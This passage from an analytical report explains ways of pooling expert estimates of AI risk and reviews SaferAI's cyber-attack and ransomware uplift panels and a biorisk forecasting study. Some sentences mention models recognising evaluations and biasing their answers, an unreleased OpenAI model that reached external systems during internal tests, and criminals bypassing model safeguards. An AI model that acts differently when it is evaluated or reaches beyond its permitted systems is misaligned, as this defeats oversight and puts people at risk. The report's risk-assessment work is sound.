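*B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C* and *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*.

Suppose an expert estimates how many of every 100 attempts at one step of an attack would succeed. Her lowest estimate is 30, her best 40 and her highest 60, and she is 70% confident that the true number falls within that range. Scaling the range to 90% confidence gives a lower limit of 40 − 10 × 90/70 = 27.1 and an upper limit of 40 + 20 × 90/70 = 65.7.

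This formula is used only for convenience. If her uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of the best estimate, the same answers would give a range of about 24 to 72. Linear stretching can also produce impossible values. If an expert gives a best estimate of 5% and a lowest of 1%, with 50% confidence in the range, the lower limit at the 90% level is −2.2%, which the analyst has to cut off at zero. Hemming and colleagues accept these faults because the converted ranges serve mainly to let experts compare their answers, and experts can change their own ranges in the second round if they disagree with them. The shape of the distribution matters more in SaferAI's simulations, which use fitted distributions instead.

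The protocol also leaves open whether the best estimate is a mean, a median or the most likely value. The difference can be large for rare failures. In an experiment that Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright published in 2007, experts judged a safety function, a part of a system that has to act to prevent an accident. An expert might think that such a function most likely fails 3 times in 1,000 demands, but could fail much more often. If her uncertainty follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and she is 67% sure that the rate is below 10 in 1,000, then the mean of her distribution is 10 in 1,000. That mean is more than three times her most likely value, and it is the probability of failure she should assign to the next demand.

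Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth question when experts are estimating the probability of a single event. Asking an expert how confident she is that her probability lies between 60% and 90% asks for a probability of a probability, which experts find hard to interpret. A leaf claim such as the one about executives in an emergency concerns a single event, so a panel judging it would answer three questions. SaferAI asks all four questions for every factor. This is easier to defend for the steps of an attack, because attackers try them many times and an expert can think of the probability as a frequency.

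### Three doubts and a tolerance of 2%

Suppose three experts put the probability that a claim is false at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The developer will go ahead only if that probability is at most 2%.

With equal weights, the plain mean is (0.1 + 1 + 10)/3 = 3.7%, so the claim fails. The alternative is to average log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability *d* are the logarithm of its odds, *d*/(1 − *d*). The experts' log-odds are −6.91, −4.60 and −2.20, with a mean of −4.57, which converts back to a probability of 1.0%, so the claim passes. It would also pass with the median, which Delphi usually uses and which is 1% here.

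The next table shows what happens when one expert changes her mind.

| Rule | Doubts of 0.1%, 1% and 10% | Lowest doubt falls to 0.001% | Highest doubt rises to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 3.7% | 3.7% | 10.4% |
| Log-odds mean | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Median | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The plain mean depends almost entirely on the most worried expert. With three experts, it is at least a third of the highest doubt, however sure the other two are. The log-odds mean responds strongly to extreme optimism, and a single expert who gives a doubt of exactly zero makes the combined doubt zero. The median doesn't change when the highest doubt gets higher or the lowest gets lower.

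Which average is more suitable depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the three is right and there is no way to tell which, the probability that the claim is false is the plain mean of their estimates. If all three have the same information and their estimates of the odds differ from the true odds by random factors, averaging log-odds is more sensible, because an error that multiplies the odds by ten cancels one that divides them by ten.

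The plain mean and the log-odds mean also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose the company fails a test, and a failure is ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. If each expert updates her own doubt and the organiser then takes the plain mean, the result is 21%. If the organiser instead updates the earlier plain mean of 3.7%, the result is 28%. The log-odds mean is 9% either way. The order matters for the plain mean because the failed test is also evidence about the experts. The expert with a doubt of 10% had considered such a failure more likely than her colleagues had, so her estimate should get more weight afterwards. Reweighting the experts accordingly raises the 21% to 28%.

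Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a risk threshold may require conservative assumptions, while rougher estimates can be enough to decide which safeguards to work on first. By that reasoning, the plain mean is the safer choice for a 2% tolerance. The organisers should also choose the rule for combining estimates before they see them, or a developer could pick the rule that lets its system pass.

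### Combining ranges

Hemming and colleagues combine ranges by averaging the lower limits, the best estimates and the upper limits separately. The experts can follow the calculation, and nobody has to assume a distribution. But if one expert gives a range of 1% to 3% and another gives 17% to 19%, the combined range is 9% to 11%, which neither expert considers plausible. Averaging the experts' probability distributions instead gives a distribution with two separate peaks, one for each expert.

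Hemming and colleagues report that studies disagree about how well their method works. One found that it performed as well as more complex methods. Others, including Colson and Cooke's (2017) study of 73 sets of expert judgements, found that it did poorly compared with averaging fitted distributions. Hemming and colleagues keep it for its simplicity until someone tests the alternatives within the IDEA protocol.

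Combining estimates is harder in risk models, because one expert's estimates of different factors tend to be correlated. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks a year, of which 1% succeed, and another expects 1,000, of which 10% succeed. The first expects 1 successful attack and the second expects 100. If the organiser averages each factor before multiplying them, the model has 550 attacks with a success rate of 5.5%, or about 30 successes. Neither expert believes that figure, and the chance of more than 50 successes appears to be zero even though the second expert expects 100.

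Murray and colleagues avoid this by taking all the factors in each run of the simulation from one expert, chosen at random with equal probability. About half the runs would then give 1 success and half would give 100, so the chance of more than 50 successes is 50%. If the simulation instead chose an expert separately for each factor, half the runs would combine one expert's number of attacks with the other's success rate, and the chance of more than 50 successes would fall to 25%.

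Sampling one expert at a time preserves the experts' disagreement, which appears as two groups of results in the final distribution. Reporting only the average, about 50 successes, hides that disagreement. The method also gives each expert's distribution equal weight, so, like the plain mean, it is sensitive to the most pessimistic member. In a panel of five, one expert who expects enormous damage accounts for a fifth of the runs.

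### Cooke's performance weights

Equal weights give a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke's classical model, developed in the 1980s and 1990s, weights experts by their performance on seed questions, to which the organisers know or will learn the answers. For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four intervals, into which the truth should fall with probabilities *p* of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05.

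After *N* seed questions, let *s*₁ to *s*₄ be the shares of true answers that fell in each interval. The gap between her record and perfect calibration is

*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it by comparing 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*) against a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

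The information score rewards narrow ranges. The analyst chooses a background range for each question, from *a* to *b*, that is wide enough to contain all the experts' values and the true answer. If the expert's four intervals have widths *w*₁ to *w*₄ within it, her score for the question is

ln(*b* − *a*) + Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ),

and the analyst averages this over the questions. Her weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score. The analyst can also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it.

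For example, two experts might answer ten questions that each have a background range of 0 to 100. The cautious expert always gives 20, 50 and 80 as her three values, and the bold one always gives 40, 50 and 60.

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Bold | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 |

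The bold expert's ranges should have contained nine of the ten answers but contained only four. His information score is five times the other expert's, but her calibration score is more than 400 times his, so she gets about 99% of the weight. Multiplying the two scores is meant to penalize overconfidence heavily, since otherwise an expert could gain influence by giving narrow ranges that are wrong.

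With so few questions, scoring this severe can remove a good expert who has a run of bad luck. The scores also help only if experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the questions a safety case depends on, and it is hard to find seed questions about AI-enabled attacks that resemble those. Hemming and colleagues see test questions as the best way to check experts when nobody can verify their answers to the real questions, and were still working on how to add them to the IDEA protocol. They also warn that many experts struggle to give values at fixed percentages, especially when they answer remotely.

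### Scale and cost

NUREG-1150, the 1990 nuclear assessment that *Scalable Delphi* cites, examined severe accidents at five American plants. Its organisers trained the experts in probability, had them study and discuss the issues, questioned them individually and averaged their distributions with equal weights. A regulator could justify several years of this work because the plants would run for decades with much the same design.

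A small IDEA study takes far less time. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks for a single panel to answer up to 20 or 30 questions by email or in a workshop. They recommend asking no more than 15 to 20 questions a day in person, because experts get tired.

SaferAI's risk models need many more answers. A model often contains tens of factors, and the experts estimate most of them for about five levels of AI ability. With 20 factors, five levels, four questions and two rounds, each expert would supply 800 numbers. Murray and colleagues leave out factors that AI can barely change, such as steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time. Even so, one model takes up to a month of part-time work from each expert. At that rate, a panel could take nine months to work through all nine of SaferAI's cyber models, and developers might release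 several new generations of AI systems in that time.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a Delphi survey of 272 experts from companies, universities, governments and AI safety institutes. For each of 24 types of AI risk, the experts estimated the probability of harm at five levels of severity, in one scenario with no additional measures against AI risks and another with cost-effective measures. Without additional measures, the mean estimated probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage) was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

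These categories are broad, so a single figure can cover events as different as a $100 billion loss from fraud and an epidemic that kills a million people. A few high estimates can also raise the mean well above what most experts believe. If a tenth of the experts put a risk at 80% and the rest put it at 2.5%, the mean would be just over 10%. The survey can help a government decide which risks deserve attention, but a developer could not use it to judge whether a particular model is safe to release, because the questions were not about specific models.

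A panel of 272 is also much larger than accuracy requires. Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 members and cite evidence that groups gain little beyond 6 to 12. The reason is that averaging removes only the errors that experts do not share. If their errors are equally large and have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of the mean of *n* experts, as a fraction of one expert's, is

√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

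If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the typical error of the panel's average is 0.60 times a single expert's with 12 experts and 0.55 times with 272. Even with an infinite panel, it would still be about 0.55 times. Finding people who make different mistakes is more useful than adding more experts, which is why Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to look hard for variety in background, education and specialism. A large survey has other merits, such as showing how opinion varies between professions.

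### Choosing the experts

Hemming and colleagues report that age, publications, experience and peer recommendations are very poor predictors of how well someone will estimate, although organisers often choose experts by reputation. Past performance on similar questions is the best predictor, but it is rarely available. Hemming and colleagues therefore require only that experts can understand the questions, and rely on the group to make up for the weaknesses of its members.

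Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that meaningful estimates of AI risk need people who know both the field of harm, such as cybersecurity, and how AI is developing. Few people know both. Jackson and colleagues rate human domain experts as the most valid source of estimates, and expect practical knowledge of AI to become more common among them.

To test whether an expert would notice bad figures, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity specialist to review twelve baseline probabilities, after replacing three of them and their rationales with false ones. He objected to all three. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risk, but a single reviewer is weak evidence. The check also shows only that he could recognise errors as large as the planted ones, and doesn't establish that the other nine figures were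 right.

Trained forecasters could fill some of the seats. Some workshop participants noted that forecasters with good records can compete with specialists on certain questions. Others doubted that this holds for highly technical questions, such as how much an AI model's skill at a benchmark task would help a criminal with one step of an attack. SaferAI has domain experts make the estimates, after giving them forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises, and has forecasters question their reasons during the discussion. This uses the forecasters' known strengths without requiring them to understand malware.

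Language models that simulate experts are the cheapest option and the most disputed. Jackson and colleagues call it promising that some simulated experts' estimates have correlated highly with human estimates or known answers. Malcolm Murray, the lead author of SaferAI's methodology, is also an author of their workshop report, so this is not an independent assessment of his approach. The report also cites research in which models favoured well-documented situations and different models gave inconsistent answers. It recommends that simulated experts, like human ones, go through a structured process such as Delphi.

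Unlike a human panel, a model that estimates the danger of AI systems is built in much the same way as the systems it is assessing, which Jackson and colleagues raise as a further problem. As models become more capable and better at recognising when they are part of an evaluation, their answers might become biased in ways that are hard to detect. Policymakers may also distrust a model's estimate even if its record is as good as a person's. For both reasons, Jackson and colleagues favour combining model estimates with human oversight. A human reviewer would be better able to catch a bias if she wrote down her own estimate before seeing the model's, because otherwise she would be likely to anchor on it.

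## What human panels estimated about cyber-attack uplift

SaferAI has published estimates from two panels of human experts, who used an AI model's benchmark results to estimate how much the model would help real criminals carry out cyber attacks. In a small pilot published in March 2025, the experts considered a single step of an attack, creating working malware. In a study published that December, nine experts considered a complete ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment to unlock them.

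### The malware pilot

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts about a criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, installs malware and steals data or money. The experts estimated only the probability that the group succeeds with the malware. They were told to assume that the phishing had worked and that the group had full use of an AI model, for example by bypassing its safeguards.

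Murray and colleagues described the model's ability to the experts using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises. The time the fastest human team took to solve each exercise serves as a measure of its difficulty. They chose five exercises related to malware, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts how likely the group was to succeed if that was the hardest exercise its model could solve.

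The experts also received a baseline of 25% for a group with no model. This figure is a judgement too, made by professional forecasters in an earlier pilot, *Estimating the marginal risk of LLMs*, which the March paper cites as forthcoming.

Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, but two of those could not attend and two more left after the first hour. The other seven answered every question, but two had misread the questions, and the team excluded their answers. The published table of estimates therefore has five complete sets of answers and two that stop after the second exercise. One of the participants who agreed to be named co-authored the paper.

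The experts worked online in two groups, because panels of more than five people tend not to use everyone's opinion. They had fifteen minutes for each exercise: seven and a half to read and write an estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The next table gives the mean final estimates, calculated from the published answers.

| Hardest exercise the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | All experts | Number of experts |
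|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% | 27% | 28% | 7 |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 42% | 28% | 36% | 7 |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 39% | 30% | 35% | 5 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 58% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | 72% | 38% | 58% | 5 |

The leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, could reliably solve most exercises that took the fastest team up to about half an hour. Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to the estimates and concluded that such models raised the group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve nearly all of the benchmark would raise the chance to between 40% and 65%.

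None of the five experts gave a final estimate in that second range for the hardest exercise. The three in Group A said 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in Group B both said 38%. The range falls between the two groups' estimates and does not represent a shared opinion. If nothing else about the attack changed, expected damage would grow in proportion to the chance of success, by a factor of 1.5 on Group B's figures and 2.9 on Group A's.

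### Why the two groups disagreed

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Its members were impressed by the last two exercises, which they thought came close to real malware development. One wrote that even fairly good attackers struggle with the kind of firewall in the hardest exercise.

Group B thought that an exercise is an isolated puzzle, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems at once, so a model might solve every puzzle and still do little to help an operation succeed. The group also considered using a model well to be a rare skill. Both groups accepted the same facts about the model's abilities but disagreed about how much those abilities would help a criminal.

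The groups talked separately, so each heard mainly its own side of the argument. In Group A, one expert's estimate for the fourth exercise rose from 40% to 55% after a discussion with colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. In Group B, an expert noted after the discussions that an exercise's resemblance to a real network mattered more than its difficulty. The average gap between the groups on the fourth exercise grew from 18 to 25 percentage points during the discussion. The split may therefore reflect who was in which group as much as settled differences of opinion. A third round, held after the groups had exchanged their reasons, would have shown how much of the gap remained.

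The largest single revision came on the easiest exercise, where an expert in Group B moved from 75% to 30%. The first answer implied that a model able to solve a seven-minute exercise would triple the chance of success. That answer alone raised the first-round mean from 28% to 35%. The expert gave no written reason for the change, so it is unclear whether the discussion corrected a misreading or the expert gave way to the majority. A misreading is more likely, because the same expert's first answer for the harder second exercise was only 25.1%, almost exactly the baseline.

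The question was ambiguous in several ways, and Murray and colleagues noticed that experts were answering it with slightly different assumptions. Participants asked what defences the company had, how good the average criminal group was at using AI, and how much time the group had. The wording also didn't specify whether the model could solve the exercise every time or had solved it once after several tries.

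The order of the questions may have raised the later estimates. Everyone saw the exercises from easiest to hardest, and some participants said they felt inclined to increase their estimate each time. A random order would have reduced any such effect. The measure of difficulty is also imperfect. One expert gave a lower estimate for the third exercise than for the second because the third seemed tedious for humans without requiring more creativity. Leaving the times out of the descriptions might have shown whether the experts were judging the exercise or the number of minutes.

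### The ransomware panel

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models for nine kinds of attack. Human experts estimated the uplift for one, and language models playing experts estimated it for all nine.

The human panel's scenario concerns criminal groups of about ten skilled people with around $1 million in resources. They break into businesses with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched, internet-facing software. They copy each company's data, encrypt its files, and demand payment both for the decryption key and for not publishing the data. They hope for an average ransom of about $100,000.

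The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. In each of two rounds, every expert gave 200 numbers by answering the IDEA protocol's four questions about ten risk factors at five levels of AI ability. Between the rounds, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) led the experts in an online discussion. The field is small, and at least three named participants in the March pilot co-authored the December report, so the two studies do not come from separate communities.

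Six of the ten factors come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. These six cover getting into the network, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, moving between machines, disrupting the company's systems, and getting the victim to pay. The experts also estimated how many criminal groups there are, how many attacks each attempts in a year, the size of the ransom, and the cost of recovery.

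The experts' estimates varied far more for counts and amounts of money than for probabilities. That spread also grew as the hypothetical model became more capable, while the spread for probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. An expert who thinks that AI will transform ransomware can raise a 60% probability only to 100%, but can raise an estimate of the number of groups from ten to a hundred.

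The experts also disagreed for substantive reasons about the number of groups. Some thought that the need to earn trust, rather than a lack of technical skill, kept newcomers out. Most such groups are affiliates that rent their ransomware from a larger operation, which has to trust them. LockBit, once the largest of these operations, asked its affiliates for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others thought that newcomers, especially in countries with weak law enforcement, could use old ransomware code that anyone can obtain. The reply was that victims pay only criminals with a reputation for carrying out their threats.

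Experts were similarly divided over the number of attacks. A capable model could take over the slow technical work of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but a group that attacked more often would attract more police attention. Experts expected help with running malicious code to benefit weaker groups most. One objection was that a few strong groups probably carry out most attacks, so helping the weak ones would barely change the total. Eight sellers of stolen access account for 80% of all such listings, which supports this objection only indirectly.

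The chance of payment was among the most disputed probabilities. It depends on company policy and negotiation, while both benchmarks measure technical skill. Some experts noted that a model trained heavily to reason about code may be no better at persuasion. Others thought it could find more damaging files to threaten victims with, or write better messages for criminals who are not fluent in English.

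Two experts may not have answered carefully. One gave a value a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI hinders the attackers, and seems to have ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at all five levels of AI ability. With 50 sets of figures to produce, fatigue is a plausible cause, although an expert who believed that technical skill has no effect on the factor would also give five identical answers.

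### From estimates to yearly damage

The risk model calculates yearly damage by multiplying the number of groups, the attempts each makes, the probability of success and the damage per attack. The team took its baseline figures, which assume no useful help from AI, from crime reports, industry surveys and expert review.

| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) | Panel estimated uplift |
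|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 | Yes |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 | Yes |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% | Yes |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% | Yes |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% | Yes |
| Finding important systems | 70% | 85% | 95% | No |
| Moving between machines | 50% | 65% | 80% | Yes |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% | No |
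| Controlling the malware remotely | 80% | 90% | 100% | No |
| Copying data out | 70% | 85% | 90% | No |
| Disrupting systems | 60% | 80% | 90% | Yes |
| Obtaining payment | 15% | 30% | 50% | Yes |

Each step's probability is conditional on the previous steps succeeding. Multiplying the most likely values for the steps up to the disruption of systems gives a 6.4% chance that an attack works technically. At that rate, ten groups making 200 attempts each would carry out about 128 successful attacks a year, and about 38 victims would pay.

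Several moderate uplifts combine into a large one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raised the number of attempts per year from 200 to 300, the chance of getting into the network from 60% to 80%, and the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 65%. Multiplied together, these increases would raise the number of successful attacks per year by a factor of 2.6.

AI could raise the chance of technical success by a factor of about nine at most, even if it guaranteed success at every technical step the panel estimated. The number of groups and the cost of recovery have no such limit, and the experts disagreed most about these kinds of factors.

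Multiplying most likely values is only a rough guide, because some of the factors are lopsided. The most likely number of groups is 10, but 40 is possible and a negative number is not, so the mean is higher than 10. The simulation handles this by drawing values from whole distributions. For the probabilities, the team fitted beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. For the counts and amounts it used PERT distributions, which have a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*, with a mean of

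(*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6.

Using the table's low and high values as the limits gives means of 13.5 groups and 229 attempts per group, or about 3,100 attempts a year instead of 2,000. The fitted means will differ from these because the table's values are 5th and 95th percentiles, and the true limits are wider.

In the human panel's results, the mean increase in damage was above the 75th percentile of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of very high outcomes dominated the mean. Each run of the simulation uses a single expert's estimates, so one or two of the nine experts could produce this effect.

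The baseline number of attackers is uncertain by a factor of 40, even before any expert considers AI. The team began with 700 ransomware affiliates and estimated that 200 of them were groups of the right size. It assumed that 40% of those attacked businesses of the right size and that 40% of the remainder used both encryption and data theft. It then applied the share of ransomware incidents that begin with an exploited vulnerability, 29%, which left about ten groups. Less generous assumptions gave one group, and more generous assumptions gave 40.

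The team had estimates for the number of attempts of 150 from the group's working capacity, 350 from past successes, and 400 from how often a group would need to succeed to stay motivated. It settled on 200. The estimate of 350 assumed that about 10% of attacks succeed technically. Using the 6.4% implied by the table would raise it to about 550, above the range's 95th percentile.

These errors matter less for uplift than for total damage. If the true number of groups is 20 instead of 10, the damage doubles both with and without AI, so the ratio between them does not change. But a safety case with a limit in dollars depends on total damage, so every error in the baseline would affect it.

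Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage and stress that their results are not a forecast. They think the figures can help with relative questions, such as which risks to address first. For now, their advice rules out the use that would matter most to a safety case, which is showing that the probability of more than a stated amount of damage is below a limit.

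The risk model also assumes that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI model, which overstates the risk from any AI model whose safeguards work. It further assumes that defenders do not reduce the harm by responding with better defences or AI of their own. The team reasons that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. This may be true for a while, but the higher levels of AI ability in the study lay in the future, when defenders would have had more time to adapt.

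### Ranges and distance from the group

Murray and colleagues also examined whether the experts' stated uncertainty was sensible, by testing whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's mean. For each expert, they calculated the Spearman correlation between range width and distance from the mean, which compares how the two are ranked. A score close to 1 means the widest ranges came with the most distant guesses, and a score close to 0 means there was no relation. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

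The team's measure, coherence to consensus, is based on the idea that people who share the same evidence should become less certain when they find that their peers disagree. By this measure, some of the nine experts adjusted their uncertainty and others hardly did. The team says that it does not test calibration, because all the experts might be far from the true value.

Calibration depends on how often experts' ranges contain the true value. The study has no true values, so its coherence scores can't show whether the experts were calibrated. Suppose eight experts think a model would lead to about 20 criminal groups and a ninth says 60, all with narrow ranges. The ninth expert's answer lowers her coherence score, but if the true number were 60, only her range would contain it. If it were 200, the eight would still be coherent, but all nine ranges would have missed.

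The assumption of shared evidence also fits poorly with the purpose of a panel, since organisers look for specialists who know different things. An expert in ransom negotiations who disagrees with eight malware analysts about ransom payments has no obvious reason to widen her range.

Scale may affect the scores too. A range for ransom payments can be tens of thousands of dollars wide, while a range for a probability can't be wider than 1, and distances from the mean differ in the same way. The team's description mentions no adjustment for scale. If the calculation pooled all the factors without one, an expert could get a fairly high score simply by answering questions in different units, and the mean of 0.38 would overstate the experts' performance.

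### The gap between benchmark and attack

In the pilot, Murray and colleagues' two groups were divided by what they call the inference gap, the gap between an evaluation's result and what that result means in the real world. They suggest that the largest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements matter, and that building more exercises of the same kind won't help.

The ransomware study had the same difficulty with more factors. It used Cybench for factors that involved creative use of tools or cryptography, and BountyBench for factors that involved exploiting real software. BountyBench is a set of real vulnerabilities from programmes in which companies pay people to report flaws. The team found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, so the experts had to judge a model's value in a ransom negotiation from its technical results.

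The experts' estimates rose more steeply with difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. The experts may have found real vulnerabilities more relevant to real attacks, as Group B's argument in the pilot would suggest, or the five BountyBench tasks may have covered a wider range of difficulty. Murray and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. Asking the same experts about the same factor, using tasks from both benchmarks matched for difficulty, would distinguish between them.

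The pilot's main recommendation is to measure uplift directly, by comparing people who have a model with people who do not. How practical this is depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 36% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 270 teams with the model and 270 without. The dispute about the most capable models would be much easier to settle. Group A expected teams using a model that could solve the hardest exercise to succeed 72% of the time, while Group B expected 38%. If one of these estimates is right, fewer than 20 teams would usually be enough to tell which.

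Such a trial would have its own inference gap, since volunteers in a laboratory face no police or real defenders. Nobody can run one with a hostile state's hackers. A trial also needs an existing model, whereas a panel can consider future ones. Even so, a trial at one level of ability would show which experts better understood the link between benchmark results and attacks, and an organiser could then give more weight to their estimates for higher levels.

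### Where models stood, and what attack data show

Models moved quickly through the levels the panels considered. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025. By that autumn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 exercises Anthropic ran. It solved 99% of the easy exercises, 50% of those that took the fastest human team 21 to 90 minutes, and 14% of the harder ones.

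Models were therefore well past the first of the pilot's five levels, the seven-minute exercise. The ransomware team placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at roughly the second level, a 42-minute exercise, assuming that the exercises it could solve were the easier half. The pilot experts' mean estimate for a model at that level was 36%. The ransomware panel had considered different exercises, and the team estimated that models had reached the second of that panel's five Cybench levels.

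Progress on BountyBench was harder to place on the difficulty scale. The best result the team knew of came from OpenAI's o3 model, which detected 5 of 40 vulnerabilities with three tries at each. These were at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the team's ranking of difficulty. The team added the positions to get 113, then worked out how many tasks, counting from the easiest, they could include without the sum of their positions exceeding 113. The answer was 14, because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105.

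The experts had assumed that a model that could solve a given task could also solve all the easier ones. The actual model had solved two of the 14 easiest tasks and three much harder ones, so the experts' estimates were based on a pattern of ability it did not have.

The team also appears to have made a slip in the last step. It chose the second of the human panel's five BountyBench levels to represent the best existing model, on the grounds that this task ranked 13th. But its own table ranks that task 16th and a different task involving the same software 13th. Under its own rule, the team should have chosen the easiest of the five levels, which would have lowered the estimates of what existing models could do.

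All these results date from October 2025 or earlier, and the BountyBench results were already missing the newest models at that time. A year later, models have very probably passed more of the levels that were hypothetical for the panels. The unreleased OpenAI model that reached external systems during internal tests is also evidence of this, although the incident produced no benchmark score.

Data on real attacks provide only a loose check on these estimates. Criminals use AI, and Murray and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 account of the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. But one campaign cannot show how often such attempts succeed or how many would have happened without AI. Victims often don't disclose attacks, and attackers rarely publish their failures, so there is no reliable count of attempts from which to calculate a success rate.

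Published counts can also measure the wrong thing. One source gives 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. If affiliates made all of them, each affiliate would have made about 500 a day, so the count probably includes every phishing email or automated scan. The risk model counts only attempts to exploit a vulnerable system and estimates about 2,000 of these a year in its scenario.

One expert in the pilot estimated 28% for the seven-minute exercise, which existing models could already solve. The expert reasoned that a substantial uplift would perhaps have shown up in the real world. This argument can rule out a very large effect, but a rise from 25% to 28% would be too small to notice in crime statistics.

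Ransomware figures already change a great deal for reasons other than AI. The number of active groups rose from 68 in 2023 to 95 in 2024, according to a report the team cites. Police had broken up much of LockBit's operation early in 2024 and smaller groups were replacing it, so the rise need not mean that new attackers were entering the field. Ransom payments fell by 36% in the same year, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis. Changes this large could easily hide an uplift of the size Group B expected. Comparisons also get harder as more criminals use AI, because recent data no longer show what happens without it. Murray and colleagues accept in their methodology paper that the shortage of data on harm from AI makes risk models difficult to validate.

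## What human panels estimated about biological uplift, and the results that can check them

There is no reliable attack data against which to check the cyber panels' estimates. Panels on biological risk estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, which cannot be checked yet either. But experts and forecasters in this field also made predictions that later results could test, including when language models would match virologists on a demanding test and how many novices would complete a series of laboratory tasks with and without AI models.

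### The 2025 study of epidemic risk

The main study is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute surveyed 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biology or biosecurity. It recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a professional consortium, think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Twenty-seven of the experts claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two.

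The participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated it under thirteen scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached a certain capability by early 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. In another, AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus.

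| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA and RNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. By these figures, the safeguards and the screening together remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But a developer could not claim all of that reduction in its own safety case, because the screening depends on laws governing companies that sell DNA and RNA.

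Experts' median risk estimate rose slightly more when they assumed a model had a high test score than when they assumed half of non-experts could make influenza virus. This is odd, but medians from separate questions need not be consistent, and experts may have thought that a model with such a score would also help skilled biologists. Several other capabilities raised the estimate by about the same amount, so the estimates are of little use to a developer choosing which capability should trigger stronger safeguards.

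The institute's summary mentions no Delphi rounds. It gives a 95% confidence interval around each median, which indicates how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, not how much the experts disagreed. For a later survey by the institute, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people a similar question that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. If a regulator had set a limit of 0.1% a year, at least a quarter of the panel's estimates would have been below it and at least half above it.

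### The date the panel missed

Most participants in the 2025 study thought that AI would not match the best virology team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than those participants expected. AI had probably also reached another of the thirteen capabilities, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

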